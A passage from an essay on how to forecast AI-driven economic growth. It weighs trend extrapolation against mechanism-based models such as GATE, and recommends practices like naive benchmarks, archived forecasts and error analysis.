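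Measures of task automation could provide evidence before growth changes. Suppose, for illustration, that one theory implies firms automate another 2% of tasks each year, a rival theory implies 0.5%, and surveys measure the yearly change with an error of 1 percentage point. By the same formula, the evidence would reach 10 to 1 after about two years. But this test compares two theories of AI, and a trend model makes no prediction about automation. Rapid automation therefore counts against a trend model only if the forecaster also has good reason to think that automation raises growth.

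Most of the disagreement may be about that second link. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. They note that Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected forecasts of AI-driven growth, instead sees the pace of AI progress as the main source of disagreement. If Karger and colleagues are right, better benchmarks of AI capability won't bring growth forecasts much closer together. Data on what happens to costs and output after a firm automates a task would help more.

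Investment and interest rates respond even earlier because they depend on expectations, but expectations can be wrong. In theory, long-run expectations for productivity growth and real interest rates should rise together. Kishor found that professional forecasters' expectations for the two moved in opposite directions before 2010 (a correlation of −0.54) and together afterwards (0.61). For much of that history, a rise in expected real interest rates would have wrongly suggested faster expected growth.

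### The case for staying near the trend

One argument for giving the trend heavy weight is that, at two and three years ahead, a simple autoregression has forecast British growth about as well as the Bank of England's models and staff. Extending the trend also assumes continued innovation rather than stagnation. Most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth near recent trends, citing historical base rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and possible bottlenecks. In all five groups surveyed, including AI company staff and people with excellent forecasting records, the median forecast was annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above typical long-run forecasts of 1.7%.

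People who build structural models sometimes discount their own models' results. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% a year over the next ten years, although GATE predicts it under some reasonable settings. He expected such growth to take longer and mentioned uncertainty about the model.

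There is also a theoretical argument for non-causal models. Castle and Hendry (2019) explain in *Seeing into the Future* that after a sudden shift in the average of the data, a model with no causal content can forecast better than one that correctly described the causes before the shift.

These results don't support using a fixed trend, because the methods that do well in Castle and Hendry's examples put a lot of weight on the latest observations and adapt quickly. Castle and Hendry list autoregressions and VARs, along with DSGE models, among the models that fail systematically after a shift. Quick adaptation helps with next year's forecast, but someone planning for 2045 has to make decisions before the errors appear.

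Ten-year forecasts show the same weakness. Kishor concludes that professional forecasters' predictions of productivity growth follow the recent past closely and miss the turning points. Kishor reports that from 1992 to 1998 they forecast growth of 1.5% a year, but it turned out to be between 2.1% and 2.7%. They had raised their forecast to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and growth then fell to 1.3%. By 2023 their forecast had fallen to 1.3%, and in early 2026 it was 1.8%.

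It also isn't obvious which trend to extend. Growth has been fairly steady for about 150 years but accelerated over the centuries before that. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, argues that it would be strange to rule out another acceleration without a deeper understanding of what drives growth. A forecaster who extends the trend of the past 150 years needs a reason for choosing it, and any good reason will involve a mechanism of growth.

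### The case for trusting the mechanism

The opposite argument is that AI could change the process that generated past growth, making old data of little use. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Coefficient Giving, 2021), Tom Davidson argues that the feedback between output and ideas in Roodman's curve made growth speed up until about 1880, and that AI able to replace researchers could restart that feedback. Many standard growth models also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. According to Epoch AI, the crucial difference is that an economy can add AI workers more easily than human ones. On this view, giving weight to the trend is like keeping data from an abandoned monetary policy in a DSGE-VAR.

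Supporters can also cite the 1990s. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* recounts that Alan Greenspan raised interest rates only gradually in 1994, although unemployment had fallen below the roughly 6% that most economists considered sustainable. He suspected that the economy could do better than the models implied, and productivity growth then picked up. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, then designated to chair the Federal Reserve, made a similar case for low rates during the AI boom. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed objected that the right response depends on whether the boom comes as a surprise, as in 1995, or people already expect it to continue, as in 1999. If people expect it to continue, they may spend the gains early and push up inflation.

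Forecasters could reasonably put full weight on the mechanism if they knew the regime was about to change, but they disagree about whether it is. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry list six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the model must use that information, the forecaster must have a way to select the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They had no clear-cut economic example of anyone forecasting a break before it happened. Greenspan's success is one memorable case, and forecasters who accepted the faster trend were wrong within a decade.

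In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous annual peak. They take the possibility seriously, but warn against high confidence because the prediction extends growth models beyond the conditions in which economists have seen them work. Economists have not seen these models tested at growth rates anywhere near 30%.

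Forecasts based on mechanisms can predict either slow or fast growth. The 14 forecasts in Cunningham's table range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to an extra 30, and both the lowest (Acemoglu's) and the highest (GATE's) are based on mechanisms. Someone who gives the trend no weight still has to choose between them, and past growth data offer little help.

So neither argument justifies giving one kind of model a weight close to 0 or 100%. The macroeconomic evidence on pooling suggests keeping both kinds, because leaving out the one that turns out to be right makes the forecast much worse. That evidence doesn't establish how to divide the weight or whose judgement to use. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions.

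### Practices that need no estimated weights

Forecasters of AI-driven growth could now adopt several central bank habits, such as publishing a naive benchmark next to every forecast. In February 1997, official data showed that productivity had grown only 0.7% a year over the previous decade. Professional forecasters expected 1.5% and underestimated the boom, but they did considerably better than a simple extension of the past rate. Readers can see this only by comparing the two forecasts. A forecast of AI-driven growth needs at least two benchmarks, a long historical average and a rule that follows recent growth, because they fail in different circumstances. Castle and Hendry report that in simulations of one-period-ahead forecasts, averaging an econometric model, a fast-adapting rule and an autoregression often came close to the smallest error.

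Forecasters should also archive their predictions and the data they had. For AI models, they should keep the code and settings too, since changing a few inputs to a model like GATE can produce very different results. Forecasters should state in advance which data series, and which release of it, they will score the forecast against. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* by default uses the figures published 12 quarters after the first release, to give statisticians time for major revisions. By that rule, a growth forecast for 2035 would be scored in about 2039.

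In principle, forecasters of AI-driven growth can also use different methods for different horizons, although the dividing lines have to change. For the next year or two, surveys and recent data are likely to be the best guide. Up to about ten years, forecasters can add estimates of adoption and cost savings to a statistical trend. Beyond that, it is more honest to present separate scenarios with openly subjective probabilities than a single blended path. The macroeconomic record directly supports only the short-horizon approach, and the other two extend the same reasoning.

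Conditional forecasts help separate errors in a model's inputs from errors in the model itself. The Bank of England reran COMPASS with actual energy prices, and someone could similarly rerun GATE in 2030 with the actual amount of computing power to test whether its link from computing power to output holds. The survey by Karger and colleagues has the same advantage because it collects growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. However, only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored, and someone will have to judge which scenario that was.

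Stating a forecast's inputs openly matters more once governments rely on them. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that in February 2026 the CBO added an adjustment for AI to its productivity projection for the first time. It warns that premature optimism could distort revenue projections. If the CBO reports that adjustment separately each year, outsiders can check it without untangling it from the rest of the budget forecast.

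The last practice is to publish an analysis of forecast errors, as the OBR has done every year since 2011. For AI, the analysis should cover each step from capability to adoption to output, because errors can cancel. A forecaster might overestimate adoption, underestimate its effect on productivity, and still get growth right. Forecasters should also check whether people reacted to the forecast. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compare such a reaction to repairing a car's brakes and then avoiding an accident, where the driver doesn't complain that the accident never happened. If a government slowed automation after a forecast of mass unemployment, the forecast could look wrong even if it was sound.
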